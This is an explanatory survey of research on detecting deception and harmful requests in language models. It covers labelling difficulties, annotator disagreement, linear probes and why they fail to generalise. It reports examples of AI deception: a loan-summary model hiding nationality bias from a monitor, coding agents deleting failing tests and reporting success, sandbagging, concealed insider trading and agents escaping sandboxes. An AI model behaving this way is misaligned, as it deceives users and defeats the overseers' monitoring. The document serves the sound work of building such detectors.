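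Labels can also be wrong when a prompt changes what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They found it very hard to make Gemini abandon this claim without strong contrary evidence or prompts that resembled jailbreaks, whereas telling it to stop role-playing almost always ended the personas from MASK. Obedience to the system prompt does not easily explain the difference, because the instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same lasting effect. They conclude that the original prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, and labelling it as a lie would teach a classifier to treat such mistakes as deception.

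This problem is hard to avoid because the neutral question shows what the model believes in a neutral setting, and the developer has to assume that the model still believes it under pressure. Asking again during the pressured conversation would not test that assumption, since a model that is keeping up a lie would repeat it.

The third explanation, reflex, concerns how the model came to produce the false statement. Smith and colleagues divide deception, from the stick insect's to the poker player's, into three levels. Passive deception is the kind the deceiver cannot switch off. Conditioned deception comes from instinct or learning, like a dog's whining when it wants to go into the garden. Tactical deception aims to affect someone else's mind.

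An experimenter could test whether the dog's whining is tactical by watching what the dog does when its owner plainly doesn't believe it. If the dog keeps whining, it is probably following a habit. The equivalent experiment with a language model is to give it different information about its audience and check whether its behaviour changes to match.

One model that needs such an experiment summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decides whether to grant the loan. Its training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned to hide its reason, or just acquired a habit of describing these applicants harshly. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more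 likely because the training task was narrow. A developer could test this by telling the model that the monitor is off and checking whether nationality reappears in the summaries.

The distinction matters for scoring detectors as well as for training them, because a test set that mixed tactical and reflexive deception would make a good detector of tactical deception look mediocre. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) predicts that the two differ internally, because a tactical deceiver should represent what its audience believes and what it would gain by misleading them, while a model that deceives reflexively, from a trained habit, need not represent either.

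*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that even a preference for the false answer may have some cause other than a wish to mislead the recipient. A false report also does not show that the model decided on it in advance. The paper's last experiment examined where the deceptive strategy came from. In the simplest condition, the model was told only that it was Alpha, a trading system for a fictional company. If the model deceived in that condition, it could still have learned the strategy from its pretraining text rather than devised it itself.

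Researchers who study animals face similar difficulties but have more evidence. Hunger or fear is usually a reasonable guess about what an animal wants, and researchers can often infer what it believes from what it wants and does. Nobody has an equally good guess about what a language model wants. A person's actions can also reveal that their statements are insincere, but a model's only actions in a conversation are its statements. If it contradicts itself, either statement could be the sincere one.

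### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways of obtaining better labels. They think all five are worth pursuing but that none is sufficient.

One approach is to ignore intent and look for statements the model believes to be false. Examples of these are much easier to produce than examples of strategic deception. A detector for them could also help catch deception if someone questioned the model after each task and ran the detector on its answers. But labelling them still requires knowing what the model believes. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger phrase may know that its answer is wrong, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. It is also unclear whether lines spoken in a role-play should count as false statements.

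Another source of labels is the model's written reasoning. If the model writes that it will mislead the user and then does so, the label is fairly certain. But this method labels deception as honest whenever the model does not write about it. Every positive example would then contain an explicit plan to deceive, so the classifier could easily learn to detect the stated plan instead of the deception. Future models may also deceive without writing anything incriminating, because they can do more reasoning within their activations, encode their written reasoning, or stop using natural language for it.

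Fine-tuning, or further training, offers more control. Developers can train a model to lie, but it may only learn to say false things by reflex. They can also implant a belief by training the model on many invented documents that take a false claim for granted, and then see whether the model lies about it. Smith and colleagues cite a case study in which implanting a belief sometimes failed, especially when the claim was implausible. Developers therefore still have to test for the belief, as they would with an ordinary model. If they then train the model to hide the belief, they can no longer test for it by asking and have to find other behaviour that it affects. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that existing models trained to lie often don't hold the belief they are supposed to contradict. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built 13 models trained to lie and verified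 their hidden beliefs.

Researchers can also collect deception that occurs without a staged scenario, for example when a coding agent cheats on a task and reports success. The agent's actions can reveal a belief that its report contradicts. However, these cases are usually open to more explanations than a designed experiment, and many may be habits that training happened to reward. In November 2025, Smith and colleagues thought that models might not yet deceive strategically in natural settings. In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues cited recent incidents in which agents escaped their sandboxes and attempted to mislead people. These incidents give researchers more cases to study, but they still have to determine why each agent acted as it did.

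The remaining option is to train on simple cases and hope that the detector generalises to strategic ones. Smith and colleagues object that even if this works, nobody can confirm it without some reliably labelled strategic cases, and a company would want that evidence before it paused a deployment because of a detector's warning. Detectors do not always generalise well. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* that their trained detectors barely outperformed prompted models on unfamiliar kinds of lie.

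### Knowing falsehoods

Hollinsworth and colleagues choose the first workaround and define its target precisely. A transcript contains a knowing falsehood if the model's final reply asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false, given everything that came before the reply, including its own reasoning. The statement may in fact be true, as it was for the prisoner in Sartre's story. They accept any one of three grounds for saying that a model believes something:

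1. **Evidence in the context.** The earlier part of the transcript clearly supports the belief. For example, a tool reports that a software test failed, and the model then tells the user that it passed.
2. **Neutral elicitation.** The context contains a pressure that, given the model's training, should push it towards the false statement. After a minimal change that removes the pressure, the model very probably states the opposite, and nothing in the changed context gives it a competing incentive.
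3. **Belief instilled by training.** The model predicts some body of training text well, and it could not do so without having absorbed the fact. This covers facts from the original training and facts that researchers added later.

They call a falsehood contextual if the first ground applies, and introspective otherwise. Researchers can label a contextual falsehood from the transcript alone, so they can reuse the example with any competent model. Falsehoods about well-known facts are nearly as easy to reuse, since almost every model will have learned those facts. Labelling an introspective falsehood requires knowledge of the particular model. For example, if a model denies having a hidden goal, the transcript does not show whether it has one.

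The definition makes labelling more consistent, but each way of establishing what the model believes still rests on an assumption. Evidence in the context establishes a belief only if the model takes the context seriously, which is doubtful in the White House scenario. Eliciting the belief in a neutral setting, with a minimal change to the prompt, leaves fewer differences than asking a separate question would, but the pressure could still have altered the belief. A model might also predict invented documents well by learning what such documents contain, without accepting their claims. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that their approach avoids many, but not all, of the problems raised by Smith and colleagues.

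They estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their training data are wrong, which would be about 1,200 transcripts. They made this estimate by comparing the labels with the judgement of Claude Fable 5, which received a similar definition of a contextual falsehood. The figure shows that the labels follow the definition closely, but it does not test whether the models in the transcripts held the beliefs that the definition attributes to them.

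The narrower target also leaves out a good deal of deception. Mary's answer about Valentino's illness was true, so a perfect falsehood detector would not flag it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* distinguishes fabrication from omission and from pragmatic distortion, in which a statement misleads through what it implies. A coding agent could use the last two by deleting a failing test and reporting that all remaining tests passed. MASK also excludes omissions. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) examines the problems with treating deception detection as falsehood detection.

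A follow-up question can make some of these cases detectable. If the operator asks the coding agent whether it removed any tests, the agent must admit that it did, evade the question or say something false. This works only if the operator thinks to ask a question that covers the omission.

Because the definition does not require an intent to deceive, it also includes statements that deceive nobody. If a user asks a model to say that the Moon is made of cheese and it does, it has made a statement it believes to be false. A developer who wants to detect deception must either remove such examples or accept that the classifier will flag them.

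### How far people disagree about harm

Annotators can see the whole text of a request, but they may disagree about whether it is harmful. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) measured this disagreement in *PLURIHARMS*. They started with 5,692 prompts from an existing safety benchmark and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write 11 versions of each, from entirely benign to unambiguously harmful. In one example they gave the model, the benign version asks how pin tumbler locks work, the middle version asks how to open a basic lock with everyday items, and the most harmful version asks for a fast, quiet method that leaves no trace.

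A search algorithm selected 150 prompts covering many topics from the resulting 62,612, with 64% of the selected prompts at the three middle levels. One hundred people in the United States then each rated all 150 from 0 to 100, giving 15,000 ratings. The instructions used a question about the weather in Seattle and a request for help with trafficking children to define the ends of the scale.

People largely agreed about extreme cases. On six additional prompts used as a check, the three harmful ones averaged 92 and the three benign ones averaged 7. People disagreed most about prompts designed to be at levels 0.4 to 0.8 on a scale where higher levels are more harmful. One prompt that divided them was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. Either a student writing an essay or a person in crisis might ask this.

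Li and colleagues used regression to find out what predicts the ratings. They report R², the share of the variation in ratings that a set of predictors accounts for:

| Predictors | R² |
|---|---|
| Features of the prompt, such as the type of harm | 0.273 |
| Traits of the annotator | 0.023 |
| Traits of the annotator and their combinations | 0.069 |

Prompts that involved harm to children, self-harm or crime received higher ratings, while those that involved psychological or social harm received relatively lower ones. Annotators gave higher ratings if they had experienced more online toxicity or used social media more often, and lower ratings if they were men, liberal or more educated. Some traits also slightly changed how much particular topics affected the ratings. For instance, political affiliation affected how strongly annotators reacted to harm involving children.

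An annotator's demographic group is therefore a weak predictor of how that person will rate a given prompt. Even the prompt features leave most of the variation in ratings unexplained. Some of the remainder presumably comes from inattention or chance, but some must come from stable differences between individuals, because a person's earlier ratings help predict their later ones.

### Averaging the disagreement or modelling it

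To test this, Li and colleagues gave language models ratings for 100 of the prompts and asked them to predict each person's ratings of the other 50. In one condition the examples carried that person's own ratings, and in the other they carried the average of everyone's. The table shows the mean error on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Fitted to the individual | Fitted to the average |
|---|---|---|
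| GPT-4.1 with 100 rated examples | 0.196 | 0.254 |
| GPT-4.1 with a written summary of the rater's values | 0.233 | 0.260 |
| SafetyAnalyst, a specialised safety model | 0.311 | 0.361 |

Average ratings hardly helped GPT-4.1, which had an error of 0.263 with no examples, but individual ratings helped considerably. Part of this improvement may come from how people use the scale. Someone who rates everything 20 points higher than average is predictable but may still rank the prompts in the same order as everyone else.

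Li and colleagues tested WildGuard, a guard model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. Its error was 0.403 when they used its yes-or-no decisions and 0.364 when they used its probabilities, compared with 0.386 for random guessing. This is a harsh test because WildGuard's developers did not design it to predict ratings, but it shows how much information a binary label loses when opinions vary by degree.

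Majority voting discards the same information from the training data. If 51 of 100 annotators call one request harmful and 99 call another harmful, both receive the label y = 1. A developer who keeps the individual judgements can instead use the proportions, 0.51 and 0.99, as the labels, without changing the classifier. The logistic loss for each request is then lowest when p equals the proportion, so training pushes the classifier towards middling scores for contested requests and high scores for those that nearly all annotators call harmful. Using proportions still treats annotators as interchangeable, and a sample of English-speaking Americans, such as the one Li and colleagues used, may agree on requests that would divide people elsewhere.

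A classifier can also be trained to predict each user's own judgement, but whether this is appropriate depends on who would be harmed. It makes sense for a filter that hides insults or graphic descriptions from the user. When a user asks about weapons, however, the people at risk are outside the conversation, and a classifier fitted to the user's judgement would be most lenient towards those who see least wrong with an attack. In such cases, the operator has to choose one threshold for everyone, and can use disagreement among raters to identify which requests the written policy needs to address explicitly.

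## What classifiers learn when trained on harmful requests

Classifiers for toxic comments relied on surface features years before developers needed classifiers for chatbots. Research in 2017 and 2018 examined how identity words, such as "atheist" or "queer", could make a classifier treat a harmless comment as abuse. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found a similar effect for dialect. A classifier trained on about 25,000 labelled tweets flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Part of the bias came from the labels. When Sap and colleagues told annotators the likely dialect of tweets in African American English, the share of "offensive to someone" ratings fell from 42.5% to 33.1%. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*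 (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the bias in all five Twitter data sets it examined. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) substantially reduced the false positives by training a classifier to detect toxicity while relying less on signs of dialect. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) still listed the bias among the faults of existing systems.

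Developers often train classifiers for harmful requests on harmful examples from one collection and harmless examples from another, so the classifier can learn to separate them by any difference between the collections, even one unrelated to harm.

### High accuracy on familiar collections

Wang and colleagues tested how well probes transfer to new sets of prompts. They gathered seven sets of harmful prompts and four sets of harmless ones, using at most 500 prompts from each. They then recorded activations in open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Their main probe was a maximum-margin classifier, like the one in the four-feature example. When they trained it on one harmful and one harmless set and tested it on held-out prompts from the same two sets, its accuracy was consistently above 98%.

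They then trained probes on one of two harmful sets and Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and tested them on three sets absent from training. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so accuracy on them equals recall. Dolly contains only harmless requests, so every error on it is a false positive.

| Model | Harmful training set | In-distribution accuracy | Recall on HarmBench | Recall on AdvBench | False positives on Dolly |
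|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 16.5% | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 30.5% | 43.4% | 16.0% |

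The Gemma probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a tenth of the harmless Dolly prompts but none of the harmful requests in HarmBench. A Qwen2.5-14B probe had the highest recall, but it still missed more than half of the requests in each of the two harmful sets. Larger models gave no better results than smaller ones.

Grammar may explain part of the failure. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that separated questions from instructions would do almost perfectly in training and then label nearly all of AdvBench harmless. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation separately, but their results for different layers are consistent with it. In three models, probes reached 94% to 98% in-distribution accuracy using activations from the first layer, where the model has done very little processing.

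Naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases, were nearly as accurate as the probes in-distribution, with accuracy ranging from 84% to 100% and mostly above 95%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes may rely on similar patterns, but it shows only that the test cannot distinguish a probe that responds to meaning from one that responds to words. Suppose every harmful prompt in a test mentions a weapon and no harmless prompt does. A program that looks for the names of weapons and an experienced police officer would both get full marks, and we could not tell from their marks how either of them identified the harmful prompts.

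### Swapping the content and keeping the form

The content-swap test provides more direct evidence because it changes what a sentence asks for while keeping its form. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous terms in harmful prompts with innocent words that sound or look similar, without changing the grammar. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The new sentences are harmless, so a classifier should pass them. Across three models, four harmful sets and two harmless ones, the probes passed only 8% to 37% of the swapped sentences, which means they flagged 63% to 92% of them. They had classified nearly all of the original prompts correctly. (One passage in the paper describes the lower accuracy as the expected result for a classifier that understands harm, but the paper's later experiments treat "harmless" as the right answer.)

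The test shows that the probes can flag a prompt that has no harmful content. Content still made some difference, since the swap alone led the probes to pass up to 37% of the sentences. If sentences beginning "How to make" appeared only among the harmful training examples, the probes also could not have learned that the form was irrelevant.

Wang and colleagues next asked GPT-4o to paraphrase the harmless swapped sentences from AdvBench and HarmBench. The probes correctly classified 83–100% of the paraphrased sentences as harmless, up from 21–37% before paraphrasing. The researchers conclude that the probes depend heavily on instructional patterns, meaning the typical phrasing and structure of harmful requests.

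This conclusion would be stronger if the paper had also reported results for paraphrased harmful prompts. A probe that classified every GPT-4o paraphrase as harmless would do just as well on the paraphrased harmless sentences. A probe could behave this way because an earlier OpenAI model wrote most of Alpaca, and GPT-4o's paraphrases may resemble Alpaca in style.

Maruyama and Pace found evidence that paraphrasing introduces a new surface difference. In an exploratory research post, they studied directions for harm in Olmo 3 7B, an open model with published snapshots from throughout its training. They tested whether each direction ranked the harmful originals in Wang and colleagues' prompts above their harmless versions. With the swapped sentences, the ranking was close to chance in the untrained network (an AUROC of roughly 0.5 to 0.7) and improved as training progressed. With the paraphrased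 sentences, the AUROC was already elevated early in training, when the network had learned little about harm.

The improvement on swapped sentences is also evidence that such directions capture more than form. A harmful prompt and its swapped version have the same form, so a direction that ranks them correctly must depend on their content, or at least on the words that carry it.

### Trigger words

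Wang and colleagues also tested probes on the safe prompts in *XSTest*, such as the question about killing a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them, which Wang and colleagues attribute to trigger words. Some of these errors may come from the prompts' form instead, because many are short questions, unlike the harmless training prompts. Testing similar questions without violent words would show how much the words contribute.

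Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained probes for individual kinds of harm and scored each word of a text in its context. Some probes gave high scores to words in plainly harmless sentences. "Weapons" scored 0.92 in a sentence about a chef sharpening his "cooking weapons", "threat" scored 0.85 in a forecast of thunderstorms, and "client" scored 0.83 in a sentence about a new puppy. Shah and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate errors, so the examples don't indicate how common errors are.

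### Telling data sets apart

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmless data set and one harmful data set, so a probe could separate the classes using any feature that distinguished the two data sets. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that the punctuation at the end of a prompt was enough to separate AdvBench from a cleaned version of Alpaca with an AUROC above 0.99. Wang and colleagues do not describe removing final punctuation from their prompts.

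More varied training data make this shortcut less useful. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 data sets with about 105,000 prompts. They include ordinary requests, direct requests for harmful help, jailbreaks (which try to talk a model out of its safety training), and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads). Fomin trained a probe on all but one of the data sets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each data set. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same data sets, and 0.912 when the test data set was left out of training.

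Both Fomin and Wang and colleagues tested probes for Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench, HarmBench and Dolly:

| Training data | Recall on AdvBench | Recall on HarmBench | False positives on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions (Wang and colleagues) | 15.2% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval (Wang and colleagues) | 41.7% | 29.0% | 14.0% |
| All of Fomin's data sets except the one tested | 90.8% | 42.8% | 0.4% |

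The probes also differed in training method, so the broader data may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the low recall that Wang and colleagues measured is not a fixed limit of linear probes. Recall on HarmBench was still below half, which would have been hard to predict from the result for AdvBench, another set of direct harmful requests.

Fomin's probe could also have used differences between data sets, because most of them contained only harmful or only harmless prompts. A separate classifier identified which data set a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. But the drop in accuracy on new data also occurred in data sets that contained both kinds of prompt. In one that was split evenly, for example, accuracy was 94.5% when the probe had trained on other prompts from it and 69.1% when it had not.

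To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. If a feature has weight w in a classifier trained on everything, and weight w₍₋ᵢ₎ in one trained without data set i, its retention is

r = minimum over i of (w₍₋ᵢ₎ / w)

A feature with r near 1 is useful whichever data set is missing, while the weight of a feature with r near 0 depends on a single data set. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if r was below 0.5, and found 14 shortcuts among the 50 features with the largest weights. One of them occurred much more often in harmful prompts than in harmless ones, but lost 97% of its weight when one data set was missing. The count would be 7 with a cut-off of 0.3 and 28 with a cut-off of 0.7.

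Removing the 14 features barely changed the AUROC, because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the 14 features cause the drop on new data. In another experiment, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the data sets. Accuracy on new data sets fell by 1.75 percentage points on average, but it rose by 21.4 points on a collection of email attacks and fell by 34.4 points on a collection of attacks on AI agents.

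Some information about a prompt's source therefore also appears to help detect harm. If one collection is full of requests about fraud, for instance, the topic of fraud identifies the collection and is also a reasonable warning sign. A developer cannot delete everything that distinguishes the data sets and expect the remaining features to represent harm.

### Asking the model directly

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models whether each prompt was malicious and told them to reply only "Yes" or "No". The models were right for at least 99.8% of the prompts in Alpaca and Dolly, at least 99.2% in AdvBench and at least 96.5% in HarmBench. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise harm but the probes don't use this ability.

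Wang and colleagues' comparison leaves out the models' answers on the hardest cases, the swapped sentences and *XSTest*, where surface features might also have misled the models. Chat models can refuse safe prompts because of particular words, as Llama 2 did.

Fomin's results support a weaker version of the conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B caught 85.8% of direct harmful requests when asked to identify them, with a false-positive rate of 4.4%. A probe on the same model caught 64.7% in data sets it wasn't trained on, with a false-positive rate of 3.7%. Llama Guard, which was trained to detect harmful requests, did better than both, catching 97.4% with a false-positive rate of 3.0%.

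The probe caught 53.1% of instructions hidden in documents and emails, compared with 7.1% for the direct question. Llama's recall on these hidden instructions depended heavily on the question's wording, ranging from 11% to 93% across four versions. The version with the highest recall also flagged 91.1% of harmless emails from one collection, so it would be useless for screening email.

### A direction that transfers

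Llorente-Saguer found a direction that ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, even in datasets not used in training. Wang and colleagues used different training data and measured something different, which may explain why the two results appear to contradict each other.

Llorente-Saguer fitted the direction to 100 prompts from AdvBench and 100 from Alpaca, after removing the final punctuation. Both collections consist of instructions, so grammar was a less useful shortcut than it would have been with ForbiddenQuestions. The harmful test prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and all the prompts were single, cleanly written English messages. The harmless test prompts included the safe part of *XSTest*, so violent words alone would not have produced a good ranking. The direction might still represent the dangerous or criminal subject matter that the harmful collections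 share, rather than harm in general.

The models were also smaller. Most had about a billion parameters, and none had more than nine billion. Wang and colleagues read the activation at the last token, while Llorente-Saguer's main method took the highest value each entry of the activation reached anywhere in the prompt. With Llorente-Saguer's method, a dangerous word near the beginning can raise the score directly.

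The largest difference may be in the scoring. Wang and colleagues fixed the decision boundary in training and counted correct classifications, whereas Llorente-Saguer mainly measured how well the classifier ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. If a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 gives every harmful prompt in a new collection 0.4 and every harmless prompt 0.2, its recall is zero but its AUROC is 1.0.

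Even Wang and colleagues' worst result could come from a probe that ranks harmful requests above harmless ones fairly well. The Gemma probe that flagged no HarmBench requests flagged 10.2% of the Dolly prompts, so those Dolly prompts scored above everything in HarmBench. If the other 89.8% scored below everything in HarmBench, the AUROC would be about 0.90. It could also be close to zero, because recall at a single threshold doesn't determine how the remaining prompts rank. Even with a good ranking, an operator would need to set the threshold correctly for a new source of prompts, and would care most about recall at a very low false-positive rate.

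Llorente-Saguer's work weakens another of Wang and colleagues' arguments. They plotted activations along the directions of greatest variation and found that harmful prompts and their swapped versions fell into the same clusters. But in the models Llorente-Saguer studied, the harm direction is almost at right angles to the direction in which harmless prompts vary most. Such a plot can therefore fail to show a difference that a linear probe would find.

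A transferable direction could represent the model's tendency to refuse rather than the harmfulness of the request. To check this, Llorente-Saguer tested versions of the models that other developers had altered to stop refusing. The altered models still had a harm direction, and it ranked prompts about as well as before.

### One direction or many

If harm is a family-resemblance category, each kind of harm might have its own direction in the activations. Shah and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B for 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. They trained each probe on 10 harmful prompts and 10 Alpaca prompts. Mean accuracy on held-out data was 90%, but a tenth of 20 prompts is only two, so this is weak evidence that the probes had learned their topics. For an out-of-distribution test, they flagged a text if any of the 55 probes flagged it. Mean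 accuracy fell to 65%, even though HarmBench requests should be easy to tell apart from the harmless texts, which were school mathematics problems.

The 55 probes had almost the same weights. In all but one of the model's layers, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the weights. The small differences between probes did not reflect their topics. When Shah and colleagues clustered the probes by their weights, the clusters matched the broader categories of harm no better than chance.

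This might mean that the model has a single direction for harm, but it could also be because every probe used Alpaca as its harmless set. Suppose each probe's weights are the sum of two perpendicular parts. The first has length 5 and represents a way in which all the harmful prompts differ from Alpaca, such as style. The second has length 1 and is specific to the topic. The shared part then accounts for 25 / (25 + 1), or 96%, of the total squared length, even if the 55 topic-specific parts all point in different directions.

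The highest-scoring words also suggest that the probes had learned something other than their topics. The weapons probe and the data-theft probe shared nine of their top ten words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman".

However, the dominant direction does affect what Llama writes. When Shah and colleagues pushed the activations away from it, the success rate of an automated jailbreak fell from 94% to 50%. In Qwen2-7B, the jailbreak succeeded every time with or without this intervention. The probes also missed some information about harm. After Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations, newly trained probes still reached a mean accuracy of 87%.

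Maruyama and Pace compared seven categories of harm across 39 snapshots of Olmo's training. For each category, they took the direction from the average activation for Alpaca prompts to the average activation for 1,000 harmful prompts. Even in the untrained network, these directions separated harmful from harmless test prompts with an AUROC of about 0.9. That network had random weights and had learned nothing about harm, so the scores must come from differences in wording that remain detectable after random processing. When a language model rewrote the test prompts with different vocabulary, the AUROC in the early snapshots fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. The AUROC on the rewritten prompts was high again by the end of training, which suggests that the later directions captured more than particular words.

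The directions for the seven categories of harm were related but remained distinct. Violence, non-violent crime, financial crime, and drugs and weapons were close together, privacy violations were furthest from the rest, and hate speech and discrimination were in between. Some of this arrangement was already present in the untrained network, so part of it reflects similar wording rather than anything learned about harm.

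The direction found for harm in general depends on how researchers read a model's activations. Llorente-Saguer compared the direction obtained from the last token with the one obtained from the highest values across the prompt. The two were nearly at right angles in the same layer of the same model, but both ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones.

A better test of whether harm has a single direction would use different harmless prompts for each category, matched to the harmful ones in topic and style. The weapons probe, for example, could be trained on harmful and harmless questions about weapons. If the directions for different categories still coincided, a difference from Alpaca shared by all the harmful prompts could no longer explain it.

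A classifier can detect several kinds of harm even if their directions aren't identical. If the directions for two categories are 60 degrees apart, the direction halfway between them is 30 degrees from each, and a probe that uses it keeps 87% of the signal along either one (the cosine of 30 degrees). The probe loses more signal when the directions are further apart. In Olmo, a probe trained on violence and financial crime should therefore transfer better to drugs and weapons than to privacy violations.

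## Whether one detector covers different kinds of deception

A model may deny insider trading to its manager, play chess badly on purpose, or agree with a user's wrong answer. These outputs have little wording in common. A detector trained on one kind of deception will catch the others only if they share some feature, in the text or in the model's activations, and the detector learns that feature rather than a shortcut.

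### Truth probes and negated sentences

Researchers first tried to detect falsehood rather than deception. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks on a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. The networks also worked on subjects they hadn't been trained on, which suggested that they had learned something general about truth.

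Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these classifiers for LLaMA 30B and tested them on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would be about 50% accurate. In a second test, they added the versions of the test sentences without the negation to the training data, along with negated sentences about another subject.

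| Subject | Original sentences | Negated sentences | Negated sentences, with other negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

A classifier that ignored the word "not" would give each negated sentence the same score as the original, so it would be correct about 18% of the time on the scientific facts. The actual figures suggest that the classifiers took some account of negation, but not enough.

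Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the classifiers had probably learned a property that coincides with truth in the training data. The possibilities they list include being true and free of negation, being true and written in the style of Wikipedia, and being commonly believed. Better data can rule out some of these properties but not all, because developers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and most people believe those statements.

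Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, trace the failure to a second direction in the activations, whose relation to truth reverses in negated sentences. Suppose the first entry of an activation follows truth in every sentence, while the second follows truth in ordinary sentences and its opposite in negated ones. The table gives the scores of two maximum-margin probes on such activations:

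| Sentence | Activation | Trained on ordinary sentences | Trained on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, true | (1, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary, false | (−1, −2) | −1 | −1 |
| Negated, true | (1, −2) | −0.6 | 1 |
| Negated, false | (−1, 2) | 0.6 | −1 |

Training on ordinary sentences gives the weights (0.2, 0.4). The second entry gets more weight because it varies more, and the probe then ranks negated falsehoods above negated truths. Training on both ordinary and negated sentences gives the weights (1, 0), which removes this reversal. A classifier based on this idea separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy. Adding negated sentences helped Levinstein and Herrmann much less, perhaps because their four-layer networks were flexible enough to learn a separate rule for each kind of sentence.

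Transfer between topics is a weak test if the format stays the same. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer between lies about geography, science and history in a small Qwen model. But every prompt for a lie used the same invitation to play a fiction game, and every honest prompt was a short, direct question, so the probe may have learned to recognise the invitation.

### The instruction-pair probe

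Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tried to detect the intention to deceive instead of the falsehood of a statement. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the method and use it as their baseline:

1. Take a simple statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth."
2. Insert it as the model's reply to an instruction to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world. Then insert the same statement after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. The model writes neither reply, so the training data are off-policy.
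3. Record the activations for the tokens of the statement at one layer, leaving out the last five tokens.
4. Train a logistic regression on these activations to predict which instruction came before the statement.

The pairing removes the topic and wording of the statement as shortcuts. At the start of training, a probe with zero weights gives every example p = 0.5. By the rule for updating weights, (y − p)h, the dishonest copy then adds half of its activation and the honest copy subtracts half of its own. The combined change is

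½(h_dishonest − h_honest)

Subtracting one activation from the other removes everything they have in common, including the fact that the sentence is about whales, and leaves the effect of the instruction.

Natarajan and colleagues explain that dropping the last five tokens keeps the probe from learning to detect whether the statement is true. Counting each word and the full stop as one token, the whale example becomes "The blue whale is the", which could still end in a truth or a lie. The cut also avoids a contradiction in the training data. A model told to be dishonest would not normally say that the blue whale is the largest mammal, so the complete sentence conflicts with the instruction. A probe trained on the complete sentence could learn to detect this conflict, which would be absent when a model follows an instruction to lie.

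To use the probe, a developer averages its scores over the tokens of a new reply and compares the result with a threshold. Liars' Bench, a benchmark of 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models, sets the threshold so that a probe flags 1% of replies to everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on short factual statements, and it did surprisingly well on tests that included concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on an evaluation), with AUROCs above 0.96 for Llama-3.3-70B. But a high AUROC does not guarantee useful recall at the 1% threshold. In *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), an instruction-pair probe separated one set of 139 lies from honest replies with an AUROC of 0.936 but flagged none of the lies at that threshold.

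### False alarms on fiction and honest replies

Natarajan and colleagues found that the probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, though these deceive nobody. They cite earlier work by J. Levy, who concluded that similar classifiers mainly separated factual recall from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

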